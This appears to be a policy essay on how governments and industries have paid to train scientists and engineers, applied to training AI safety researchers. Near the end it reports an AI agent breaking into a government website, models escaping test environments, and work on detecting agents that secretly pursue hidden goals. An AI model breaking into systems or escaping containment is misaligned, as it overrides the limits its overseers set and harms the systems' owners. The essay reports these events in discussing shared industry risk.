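These findings don't transfer directly to research. Apprentices needed only eight years of schooling to apply, and even in the high-skill sectors only about a tenth of the workforce were professionals. A chemical company that has no use for such an apprentice might gladly train a chemistry graduate. Still, the study suggests that a quota or a flat-rate grant would be unlikely to produce much training at firms whose experienced staff have more valuable things to do.

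### What a levy on frontier AI companies might look like

These older schemes provide only indirect evidence of how a levy on frontier AI companies would work. Like builders, the companies hire from a pool of people who move between employers, and a grant could make it worthwhile to train someone who may soon leave. Relabelling existing training would be at least as easy as it was for British employers, because almost any course in machine learning is useful for safety research. A company could present its ordinary induction for engineers as safety training. An inspector would need to know the field well to object, and experienced researchers who inspected courses full-time would not be doing research.

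With only a few payers, each company would have less incentive to claim money for training it already provides. Suppose five companies of equal size fund the scheme and one of them gets 100 for a course it was already running. If the levy rises to cover the cost, that company pays 20 of it. In construction, where some 39,000 firms paid the levy in 2010, a firm making the same claim would have paid practically none of the cost. But five companies could dominate the board that was supposed to supervise them, and under the construction board's rule on employer support, any three of them could end the levy.

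Payroll may be the wrong base for a levy on AI companies, because they spend so heavily on computing that payroll is a poor guide to their size. The British film industry based its voluntary levy on production costs, and an AI levy could similarly be based on spending on computing. Even so, a payroll levy might raise plenty for a small field. A company with 5,000 employees who earn 400,000 dollars on average has a payroll of 2 billion dollars, so a levy of half a per cent would raise 10 million dollars, enough to train 100 people for a year at 100,000 dollars each.

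The grants matter more than the levy. If Colombia is any guide, companies whose senior researchers are very busy will pay the levy and train nobody unless the grant covers the mentor's time. Construction employers can already put grants towards a skilled trainer's time. Non-profit institutes and universities should probably be able to claim grants without paying the levy, as small builders do, and perhaps at a higher rate. They can't match the companies' salaries, so they stand to lose many of the people they train. In Bornemann's model, the employer that loses more of its trainees should get the larger subsidy.

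A levy would not keep the people it trained in safety research. For that, a government would have to attach conditions to the grants.

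## The National Defense Education Act and federal support for American graduate students

American taxpayers paid for much of the country's expansion of scientific training during the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and many Americans concluded that Soviet universities were producing more and better scientists than American ones. Eleven months later Congress passed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which cited an "educational emergency" and offered loans to students, fellowships to future professors and laboratory equipment to schools.

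The Act argued that the country's security depended on the skills of its young people. Security benefits everyone, including those who never employ a scientist. Unlike the British White Paper of 1962, the Act didn't mention poaching.

Sputnik probably sped up the passage of the National Defense Education Act more than it inspired it. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, describes the Act as the culmination of nearly a century of development. Earlier proposals for federal aid to education had failed because of disputes over racial segregation and church schools, and fear that Washington would control the curriculum. The Act forbade federal officials to direct what any school taught, and after Sputnik, legislators found it hard to vote against a bill with "defense" in its name. Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the 10th Anniversary*, credited the Act with ending years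 of debate about whether the federal government should aid education directly.

### What the Act paid for

The Act authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. A fellow received 2,000 dollars in the first year, 2,200 in the second and 2,400 in the third, plus 400 dollars a year for each dependant. The government also paid the university up to 2,500 dollars a year per fellow towards the cost of the graduate programme. A fellow without dependants could therefore cost the government 14,100 dollars over three years, with slightly more than half going to the university.

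Fellows could study only in new or expanded programmes. Congress wanted more places for training college teachers, spread more widely across the country. The rule was also an early attempt to ensure additionality, since money for an existing programme of unchanged size might have replaced the university's own. But it was a weak test, because universities were growing anyway and a student who took a new place might otherwise have studied elsewhere.

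The Act did not limit the fellowships to science. Universities had to give preference to applicants interested in college teaching, but a fellow who joined an aircraft manufacturer instead owed nothing. The Act was a little stricter with students of foreign languages, who could get a stipend only on "reasonable assurance" that they would be available to teach or do other public service. Neither rule was a service obligation like the one Congress later attached to cybersecurity scholarships.

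The loans reached far more people. A student could borrow up to 1,000 dollars a year and 5,000 dollars in total, without collateral, at 3 per cent interest. Repayment began a year after the student left university and took ten years. The government cancelled a tenth of the loan for each year the borrower taught full-time in a public school, up to half the loan. In 1964 the U.S. Congress raised the limit for graduate and professional students to 2,500 dollars a year. Physics Today's *NDEA extension* (1964) reported that annual funding for the loans could rise to 195 million dollars by 1968.

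Such loans address the borrowing problem that weakens Becker's account of training. They also leave the borrower with most of the cost, so the government has less reason to worry about where she works afterwards.

By 1968 the programme had made 2.5 million loans and awarded 25,000 graduate fellowships, according to Johnson, and had cost 3 billion dollars. There were fewer borrowers than loans because a student could take out a new loan each year.

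### How much of the growth came from the Act?

*U.S. Doctorates in the 20th Century* (Thurgood, Golladay and Hill 2006) reports that American universities awarded 8,611 doctorates in all subjects in 1957 and 33,755 in 1973. Science and engineering made up more than half of them every year, so the number of doctorates in those fields nearly doubled at the very least.

Most of this growth would probably have happened without Sputnik. The number of doctorates rose by almost 7 per cent a year from the start of the century to the early 1970s, and by nearly 9 per cent a year between 1957 and 1973. If it had grown at 7 per cent from 1957, universities would have awarded about 25,400 doctorates in 1973, and the increase would have been two thirds as large as it was. The Act was one of several changes that contributed to the remaining third, about 8,300 doctorates a year.

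More people could go on to graduate school because a larger share of young people went to college. Population growth mattered less. People usually finished a doctorate at around 30, so those who did so in the 1960s mostly came from the small generation born during the Depression. The large generation born after the Second World War reached that age later.

Research money is a stronger candidate. Federal spending on university research rose from $1.3 billion in 1958 to $6.0 billion in 1968, in 1996 prices, and professors used part of the money to employ graduate students as research assistants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, also ran their own fellowships.

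The military draft helps explain the growth in doctorates mainly at the end of the period. Until 1968, graduate students could defer military service, which gave young men a strong reason to enrol once the war in Vietnam escalated in 1965. Many of them would have finished in the early 1970s, when the number of doctorates peaked. Deferments can't explain much of the earlier growth, because the army was drafting relatively few men before the war escalated.

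The fellowship programme was also small compared with doctoral education as a whole. If all 25,000 fellows had completed a doctorate, their degrees would have equalled about 15 per cent of the 162,071 doctorates that universities awarded in the 1960s, and some fellows would have earned one without the fellowship. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, a 2005 evaluation for the White House, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues concluded that the parts of the Act they examined "contributed to general upward trends". That description is fair, but it doesn't estimate how many scientists the Act produced. Federal research spending appears to have been the larger influence, though it grew alongside the Act's funding and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

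### The surplus of physicists

Physics grew especially fast. The number of new doctorates rose from around 500 a year in the late 1950s to more than 1,500 around 1970, according to the American Institute of Physics. By then there were too few jobs, whereas in the early 1960s employers had competed for physicists. The historian David Kaiser reports in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) that 1,053 applicants registered with the institute's placement service in 1971 and employers offered 53 jobs, though the service covered only part of the market.

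Total federal research spending fell by a fifth in real terms between 1966 and 1975, according to Thurgood and colleagues. Federal money for university research fell much less, by under 5 per cent from its peak in 1968. Academic jobs became scarce largely because departments stopped growing. Suppose universities employ 1,000 physics professors, 30 retire each year, and departments are growing by 10 per cent a year. Universities then need to hire 130 people that year. If growth stops, they need only 30, so jobs for new physicists fall by more than three quarters even though no department has shrunk.

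In *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, the Harvard economist Richard Freeman (1975) explained why so many people had trained for these jobs. Students choose physics partly because of physicists' salaries at the time they enrol, but they enter the job market years later, along with everyone else who was drawn by the same salaries. Economists call this pattern a cobweb because of the shape it makes on a supply and demand graph.

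Suppose that 1,000 physicists graduate each year and start on a salary of 100. A space programme then increases demand, and employers offer 130. Each extra 10 in salary attracts another 100 students, so 1,300 enrol. When they graduate five years later, each additional 100 graduates lower the salary by 5, so the 1,300 start on 115. At that salary, only 1,150 new students enrol. The numbers swing back and forth until they settle at 1,200 graduates a year and a salary of 120, so the first intake was too large by 100.

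This assumes that the space programme continues. If the government ends it while the 1,300 are still studying, their starting salary is 85, less than physicists earned before the boom. Something like this happened around 1970. Students then stayed away from physics, and the annual number of new doctorates had fallen below 1,000 by about 1980.

Students may not be as short-sighted as Freeman supposed. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment in American engineering courses responds strongly to career prospects and that students seem to look ahead rather than simply follow current salaries. Far-sighted students would avoid the regular swings, but they could still have been caught out in 1970, because someone who enrolled in 1965 had little reason to expect the cuts of 1969. A government that funds doctorates has to guess what the country will need in five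 or six years, which is an unusually long time in AI.

### Paying for research or paying for training

A government that wants more research can pay for it through grants, contracts and tax credits, or it can train more researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that for twenty years the United States had relied too much on paying for research and had neglected training.

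His argument starts from an identity. If researchers are the only thing that research requires, spending on research E equals the number of researchers N multiplied by their average pay w:

E = N × w.

When spending on researchers rises but the number of researchers can't, their wages have to rise. One laboratory can use a grant to hire more researchers, but it hires them away from other laboratories.

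Suppose 1,000 researchers each earn 100,000 dollars a year, and the government and private firms each spend 50 million dollars to employ half of them. The government then raises its research budget to 75 million dollars, while firms still spend 50 million. There are now 125 million dollars for the same 1,000 people, so pay rises to 125,000 dollars. The government employs 600 researchers and the firms 400. The government has spent an extra 25 million dollars to gain 100 researchers who were already doing research at the firms.

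Suppose the government keeps its research budget at 100 million dollars and spends the 25 million on training 250 new researchers, at 100,000 dollars each. Once they qualify, it has to pay 1,250 people from the same 100 million dollars.

| | Before | 25 million more for research | 25 million for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Average pay, dollars | 100,000 | 125,000 | 80,000 |
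| Employed by government | 500 | 600 | 625 |
| Employed by firms | 500 | 400 | 625 |

The last column overstates the benefits of training. The new researchers would take years to train, and at 80,000 dollars some of the 1,250 would leave for other work. The researchers who teach them would also do less research. Still, training increases the number of people who could do research, which a bigger research budget can't do while the supply of researchers is fixed.

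Romer's point differs from the usual worry about additionality because, in the example, every laboratory spends all of its grant on additional staff and the country still gets no more research.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American survey data that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the study, reports that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that Goolsbee's result reflects a general rise in engineers' pay.

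Goolsbee argues that public research crowds out private research because firms without federal contracts have to match the higher pay. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours more public research, disputes this. It cites a study in which each additional dollar of publicly funded research led firms to spend another 27 cents of their own money. This is plausible because public discoveries give firms more to build on. But if public spending raises pay, a firm's research bill grows even when it employs the same people. More private spending is therefore weak evidence of more private research, and a count of researchers would be better evidence.

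The disagreement depends largely on how quickly supply responds. In Freeman's account, higher pay attracts the next group of students, so a research budget eventually produces researchers too. Romer doubted that this worked well in America, partly because students couldn't see what scientists earned. He had an assistant begin applications to the ten best graduate departments in each of six scientific and engineering subjects. None of the 60 departments said what their graduates were paid, even when the assistant asked again. Seven of ten business schools included the information in their first reply. That is evidence that salary information flows poorly, but students can learn about salaries in other ways, and the fall in physics enrolments in the 1970s suggests that they do.

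Romer proposed paying universities to increase the share of undergraduates who take degrees in science and engineering, and creating a large new class of graduate fellowships. He also wanted graduate programmes to try new kinds of training. The 1958 Act had aimed to increase the supply of scientists and engineers in much the same way, and Romer presented his proposals as a return to that older kind of policy.

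Funding research and funding training aren't entirely separate choices, since American research grants pay for a good deal of training. When a professor hires a doctoral student on a grant, the money supports both the current research and the student's training as a researcher. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* makes this point in its study of the doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. The budget stopped growing almost as soon as it had doubled, and young biologists who had entered during the boom found it hard to start careers. The study recommends directing more grants to younger researchers, who have longer to use what they learn.

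Donors who fund AI safety research face a version of Romer's problem. The field can recruit programmers from a much larger industry, so its supply of junior staff is less fixed than the supply of physicists was. But experienced people who can lead a project are much scarcer, so a larger budget may mostly raise their pay.

### What an individual award changes

Scientists who win fellowships usually do well afterwards, but the agencies chose them because they were promising. Measuring the effect of the money itself requires comparing winners with equally promising people who got nothing.

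In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) estimated how grants to scientists who had recently finished a doctorate affected their later research. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH fund the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. An applicant just above the funding line is hardly better than one just below it, so a gap between their later careers is probably due to the grant. Using applications from 1980 to 2000, Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 per cent.

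A companion study of standard NIH research grants, worth about 1.7 million dollars each, also found about one additional publication in five years, an increase of only 7 per cent for these established researchers. A postdoctoral grant costs a small fraction as much, so the comparison seems to favour training. However, many researchers who missed a large grant found money elsewhere, so the study measures the effect of winning one particular grant rather than the effect of having any research money.

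Both results apply to applicants near the funding line, and publications are a rough measure of good science. The results also don't show whether the grants enlarged the profession. If the NIH had instead given a fellowship to the next person on the list, that person would presumably have published more.

Evidence on the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowships, which have supported doctoral students since 1952, is less exact. WestEd, a research organisation that evaluated the programme in 2002, reported that fellows got three years of support to use within five years, and that they valued the prestige as well as the money. Prestige is hard to expand, since employers value an award less when more people win it. Earlier evaluations summarised by WestEd compared fellows with highly rated applicants whom the NSF had turned down. These applicants are a better comparison group than ordinary students,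 but the fellows were probably still somewhat stronger.

In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (2005), Richard Freeman, Tanwin Chang and Hanley Chiang used records of more than 200,000 applicants from 1952 to 2004 to study how the size and number of NSF fellowships affect who applies. The NSF awarded about 1,000 fellowships a year around 2000, roughly as many as in the early 1960s, although the number of science and engineering graduates had grown severalfold. It raised the stipend from about 15,000 dollars in the late 1990s to 30,000 in the mid-2000s. When the stipend rose relative to what graduates could earn elsewhere, more people applied, and the winners had stronger academic records.

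Freeman and his colleagues concluded that larger stipends could attract some outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers. But more applications don't necessarily mean more scientists, because some of the new applicants would have started a doctorate anyway and applied only because the stipend was larger.

The fellowships do not require fellows to work for any particular employer. NORC (2015), a survey organisation, looked at where fellows from 1994 to 2011 who had completed a doctorate were working in 2012 and compared them with American doctorate holders in general.

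| Employer in 2012 | NSF fellows | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | Nearly 60% | About 50% |
| Private sector | 31% | 39% |
| Government | 7% | 11% |

Fellows were more likely to stay in universities, perhaps because the NSF picks applicants who already want academic careers. The government paid for the fellowships but employed very few of the fellows. A similar Defense Department programme has made over 3,000 awards of up to three years' tuition and a stipend, according to a review by IDA, a research institute that advises the department.

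### Fellowships and research money in 2025 and 2026

The NSF had been awarding about 2,000 graduate fellowships a year. In April 2025 it announced only 1,000, and in June it added 500. For the competition that opened that autumn, it stopped accepting applications from second-year graduate students. Those students could show reviewers some research of their own, so the change probably shifts the awards towards people whose ability is harder to judge.

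The White House also asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress refused a cut on that scale, but a budget doesn't guarantee that universities receive the money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he didn't know the details. The administration was also proposing to let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which research to fund.

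Kratsios told the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, while $5 billion would go towards using AI in science. That money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and the White House said its uses include research awards, datasets and facilities. If the number of fellowships stays low, the government will be increasing demand for people who understand AI while paying to train fewer of them, a combination that Romer criticised.

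Companies already hire most new doctorate holders in AI. The share taking jobs in industry rather than universities rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association by Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025). They argue for more federal money for basic AI research and for computing that academics can use. They write on behalf of university researchers, who would receive much of that money, but their warning about teaching is reasonable. If companies hire too many potential doctoral supervisors, universities will struggle to train the next group of students, however many fellowships the government offers.

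## Training paid for jointly by rivals in semiconductors and nuclear power

In each of two American industries, rival companies set up a shared body and paid for it voluntarily, rather than through a training levy required by law. Chip makers wanted more engineers to recruit, and nuclear power companies wanted to avoid another accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, which had hurt all of them.

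### How chip makers pay for students

According to the Computer History Museum's *1978*, the Japanese government organised joint research by the country's leading electronics companies in the late 1970s, and they then took the lead in memory chips. Few American universities did much research on silicon chips at the time, so they produced few graduates who understood them. In 1982 the American industry's trade association created the non-profit Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), with IBM vice-president Erich Bloch as chairman. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation counts Intel co-founder Robert Noyce among the executives behind the SRC.

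The member companies pay annual fees, which have generally depended on how many chips they sell. SRC spends the money on research contracts with universities, and professors use much of it to employ graduate students. Engineers from the member companies draw up the research topics, judge the proposals and keep in touch with the projects they choose. The research is precompetitive, meaning it is too far from a finished product for the members to mind sharing it. Federal agencies also contribute to some programmes.

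GrantForward, a database of research funders, lists the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) as having more than 20 member companies, over 100 universities and more than 1,200 students working on over 500 projects. SRC has sponsored over 15,000 students since it began, from undergraduates to doctoral students, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Semiconductor Research Corporation*.

It is less clear where the students went to work. In their case study *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, Logar, Diaz Anadon and Narayanamurti (2014) write that SRC kept its members satisfied by training thousands of graduate students for jobs with them. Since there were more than 15,000 students in all, "thousands" could be a fifth of them or most of them. Even an exact share would be hard to interpret. If the members employ 70 per cent of the country's chip engineers, about 70 per cent of the students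 would end up working for them even if membership gave them no advantage in hiring.

The total also doesn't measure how many extra engineers SRC produced. Many of these students would probably have gone to graduate school anyway and studied some other branch of engineering on a federal grant. SRC may mainly have changed what they studied. That would have suited the members, who were short of people who understood chips and had no particular interest in the total number of engineers.

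### Why members don't leave and let others pay

SRC's students do not work for any member company while they train, so no member risks losing an employee it has taught. Professors do most of the teaching, which leaves the members' engineers free for other work. But the members still face a version of the poaching externality, because a company that pays no fees can hire the graduates.

Suppose ten companies of equal size hire all the country's chip engineers. Supporting a doctoral student costs 300,000 dollars, and the company that eventually hires her will make 500,000 dollars more from her work than it pays her. If each company is equally likely to hire her, each expects to gain 50,000 dollars, and none will pay for her training alone. If they split the cost, each pays 30,000 dollars and expects to gain 20,000 dollars overall. However, a company that leaves while the other nine keep paying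 still expects its 50,000 dollars and saves its 30,000 dollars. Every company has the same reason to leave, so the arrangement could easily collapse.

SRC deals with this by giving members things that outsiders don't get. In its own words in Village's directory entry, *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, SRC promises members early research results and "a pipeline of relevantly educated technical talent". GrantForward also lists access to patents and other intellectual property. Engineers who have followed a student's project for several years know how good she is and have had many chances to offer her a job.

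Suppose this makes a member four times as likely as an outsider to hire the student. If one of the ten companies leaves, it has a one in 37 chance of hiring her. It can expect to gain about $13,500, less than the $20,000 it would have gained by staying. SRC can therefore tolerate some free riding, as long as members hire enough of the students.

These numbers are invented, but SRC has lasted for more than forty years even though any company can stop paying. Its larger members presumably think the fees are worthwhile. Logar and colleagues attribute its success partly to low overheads and frequent contact between companies and researchers. SRC's own account of what members get is advertising, and it would be more convincing with figures for how often members and non-members hire its students.

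### The public workforce centre that closed in 2025

Congress tried to add a much larger public version in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act told the Department of Commerce to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a government-industry consortium that would do research and "grow the domestic semiconductor workforce". Biden administration officials set up a non-profit company, Natcast, to run it. Verdict's *US Commerce Department revokes $7.4bn Biden-era grant* reports that the officials signed a ten-year agreement in January 2025, days before President Trump's inauguration, giving Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

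Natcast opened a workforce centre to pay for courses, collect data on the jobs companies were struggling to fill, and advise regional training schemes. Oregon State University's *2025 NSTC Workforce Awards Program* describes one of Natcast's calls for proposals, which offered money to train researchers, engineers and technicians. Applicants had until 11 August 2025.

About two weeks after that deadline, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he was taking the 7.4 billion dollars back. The US Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) explains that Congress had told the department itself to establish the centre, but officials had instead created "an unaccountable, outside entity". The department's objections to Natcast's legal form and use of public money had little to do with whether its training worked, which nobody could have known so soon.

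The department gave the centre's work to its own National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Work Shift, a news site about training and jobs, the institute lacked the staff and structures to take over the workforce programme, and regional leaders had badly wanted the centre's guidance. By November 2025 Natcast had shut, and the department was taking what Zhang calls a "venture-capital approach" to the money (*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, 2025).

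Natcast's member companies provided almost none of its funding, so they couldn't keep it going. Sematech, an earlier chip consortium that companies and the Defense Department funded jointly from 1987, was better protected. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Congress limited the department's power to change Sematech's research, and that the only government representative on its board had no vote. A public centre for training AI safety researchers would face the same danger as Natcast if one department paid for all of it, particularly since training a researcher takes longer than Natcast survived.

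### Training after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, although very little radiation escaped. A presidential commission criticised the operators' training, and by the end of the year the country's nuclear power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and check standards for running their plants.

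Congress also wanted government rules on training, and in 1982 it ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to issue regulations or guidance within twelve months. The NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of what followed, shows how hard the industry fought to keep control of training. When NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984, INPO's president warned that it would halt the industry's own programme and "end the march to excellence". Industry representatives argued that companies would do only what a binding rule required. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, replied that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

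In March 1985 the NRC agreed to hold off on its rule for two years if the companies kept their promises. By September INPO had set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training in Atlanta, and within five months it had accredited 131 training programmes at 31 sites. The companies were under pressure because the NRC could still bring back the rule and a senator had introduced a bill for a government training academy.

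Each company trains its own staff at its own expense, and the companies pay jointly, through their dues to INPO, for people to check the training. The academy itself does little teaching. A power company has good reason to pay to train its own operators, because much of the training is specific to the plant. The NRC licenses an operator to run a particular plant, and someone who moves to a plant with a different design must relearn much of the job. Poaching is therefore less of a worry for power companies than for chip makers.

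### How accreditation works

INPO accredits training programmes separately for different jobs, such as operating the reactor, maintaining it and protecting people from radiation. A company first evaluates its own programme and corrects the weaknesses it finds. INPO may send people to help at this stage, and it gives extra help to plants with known problems. When INPO thinks the plant is ready, a team of evaluators visits and writes a report. The company responds, and an accrediting board uses the report and the response to decide whether to accredit the programme.

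The evaluators look for what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. The company lists the tasks in a job, decides what a person must be able to do to perform each one, designs lessons to teach it, tests the trainees, and revises the lessons if trained people make mistakes at work. For example, an operator may need to notice that a valve has stuck open, so the lesson could be an exercise in a simulated control room where the trainee has to recognise the problem from a few conflicting readings. If operators at the real plant later misread the same instruments, the company has to change the exercise.

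The campaign group Public Citizen sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for leaving training to the industry. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed that Congress had ordered the NRC to set requirements, and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993, but based it on what the companies were already doing, and a company with accredited programmes did not have to change them.

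The NRC still relies on accreditation. Its observers accompany INPO's teams and attend the accrediting board's meetings. If a programme loses its accreditation, the company has to show the NRC that its training still satisfies the law, and NRC inspectors review the case at least once a year until accreditation is restored. In July 2026 a draft of the NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* confirmed that accreditation remains an acceptable way for operators of large conventional reactors to comply. INPO had not yet developed a scheme for advanced reactors, so the NRC would have to review and approve one before operators of those reactors could rely on it.

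Insurance gives companies another reason to cooperate. The American nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs more to insure. The other owners would share the cost of an accident, so they want INPO's ratings to be accurate.

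INPO also uses embarrassment. In 1985 its president, Zack Pate, said it would publicly name companies that missed the accreditation deadlines. INPO normally keeps its plant ratings confidential, but it has shown them to the companies' chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to sit among peers who know the rating and who would suffer if the plant had an accident.

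Such pressure has sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric's directors that the company's management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO had more influence once the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

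### Why one company's accident hurts the others

The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies were willing to let INPO inspect them, and to put pressure on those that did badly, because an accident at one plant threatened them all. After Three Mile Island, the public and the government blamed nuclear power in general as well as the plant's owner. The NRC imposed costly new requirements on every reactor, and the whole industry's survival seemed to be in doubt. A company that ran its own plants perfectly could still lose them because of an accident somewhere else.

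American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident directly. If the damage to the public exceeds the plant's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than 150 million dollars per reactor.

Suppose that in an industry of 50 companies, better training costs a company 10 million dollars a year and reduces its annual chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. An accident would cost that company 3 billion dollars and each of the others 200 million.

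| Yearly value of one company's better training | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| To the company itself | 3.0 |
| To the other 49 companies together | 9.8 |
| Total | 12.8 |
| Cost | 10.0 |

No company would pay 10 million dollars to gain 3 million. But if all 50 pay, each gains 3 million from its own training and 9.8 million from everyone else's, for a net gain of 2.8 million. A company would gain even more if the other 49 paid and it didn't. SRC deals with this problem by reserving some benefits for members, but that doesn't work in nuclear power, because a company that refuses to improve its training still benefits when other plants become safer. This is why INPO needs inspections, insurance conditions and the backing of a regulator, while SRC can rely on serving its members well.

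### Did better training make reactors safer?

American reactors ran better after 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000, largely because they broke down less often and spent less time shut for repairs. The number of events the NRC classed as significant fell from more than two per reactor a year in the mid-1980s to well under one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

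Some INPO members credit accreditation with making their plants safer. Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation* quotes the company's head of nuclear training, who directly links the safety of its plants to the quality of its training. His claim is plausible, given what went wrong at Three Mile Island, but he has an interest in making it because he runs the training.

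Much else changed at the same time. Companies rewrote their emergency procedures, redesigned control rooms, replaced faulty equipment and began telling one another about small failures. The NRC placed more inspectors at the plants. Owners closed some of the worst reactors. When several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, each hour a plant stood idle cost its owner more. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, gives much of the credit to better calculation of risks, according to a review of his book *Safe Enough?*.

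Accreditation spread to every plant within a few years, which left no similar plants without it for comparison. The NRC observed INPO's work from 1985 to 1987 and audited the accredited programmes at eight companies. It concluded that training was improving, but it was checking whether the companies followed the approved method, not whether accidents became less likely. INPO made the companies' training more systematic and probably made the plants safer, but how much safer is unknown.

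### What the Frontier Model Forum has paid for

AI companies with the chip makers' motive would pay for more safety researchers, while those with the nuclear companies' motive would pay for better training and stricter checks at every company, including the careless ones. So far, AI companies have jointly paid for little of either.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as 2 million dollars in the 2024 financial year and 3 million in 2025, or half a million for each of the six members. It has used that money to publish guidance on testing models and to arrange for members to tell one another about threats and weaknesses.

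It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which had 12 million dollars from the four founding companies and from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave 4 million dollars to 12 recipients in its first round and 5.2 million to 11 more in its second, which leaves at most 2.8 million. In the earlier levy example, half a per cent of one large AI company's payroll would raise nearly 12 million dollars in a single year.

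None of this pays for a training programme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round's projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most develop tests or monitoring tools. Apollo Research, for instance, is building software to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. One first-round grant paid for 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Four of the 11 second-round recipients are universities, where some of the money may support students, but the grants are for research results. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems, and training a researcher takes too long for that.

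Someone can still learn on the job under a grant. But when researchers are scarce, project money mostly moves existing ones around, as Romer argued about science in general. The fund's grants averaged less than $500,000, which would pay a small team for a year or two and give it little reason to take on a beginner.

### Are AI companies short of recruits?

AI companies compete hard for experienced safety researchers, so they might be expected to copy the chip makers and jointly pay to train university students. There are fewer AI companies than chip makers, which makes it easier to agree on a budget and to notice who isn't paying. Joint funding also doesn't require the companies to promise not to hire one another's staff, which they could not legally do. In 2010, the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over such agreements.

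However, a large AI company can already run its own fellowship and get the first chance to hire the best fellows. In a joint programme, it would have to share that advantage with its closest rivals. Chip makers accepted this partly because so few people at universities worked on silicon that no company could easily fix the shortage alone. Machine learning is one of the most popular subjects at universities, so AI safety mainly lacks people who can lead projects. Five years of doctoral funding would not supply them soon enough to help with the next few models.

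A consortium of AI companies would also have to decide who chooses the research. SRC lets its members choose, which works well because they want chips to improve and nobody else is much harmed if they choose badly. AI companies might prefer to fund students who make models more reliable over students who look for evidence that the companies' own models are dangerous. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund until the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of company executives, now manages the fund itself. A training programme managed this way would need outside reviewers to produce people willing to criticise its sponsors.

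### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

Rees's argument became easier to apply to AI in 2026. In September the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a government website with health statistics. On 10 November the government announced plans for compulsory safety duties and a new regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the duties would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia. One company's accident would bring new costs to all of them, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear plant operators.

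Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have had the shared danger in mind that month when he said that people become frightened at any suggestion that some companies might "not do the right thing" (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

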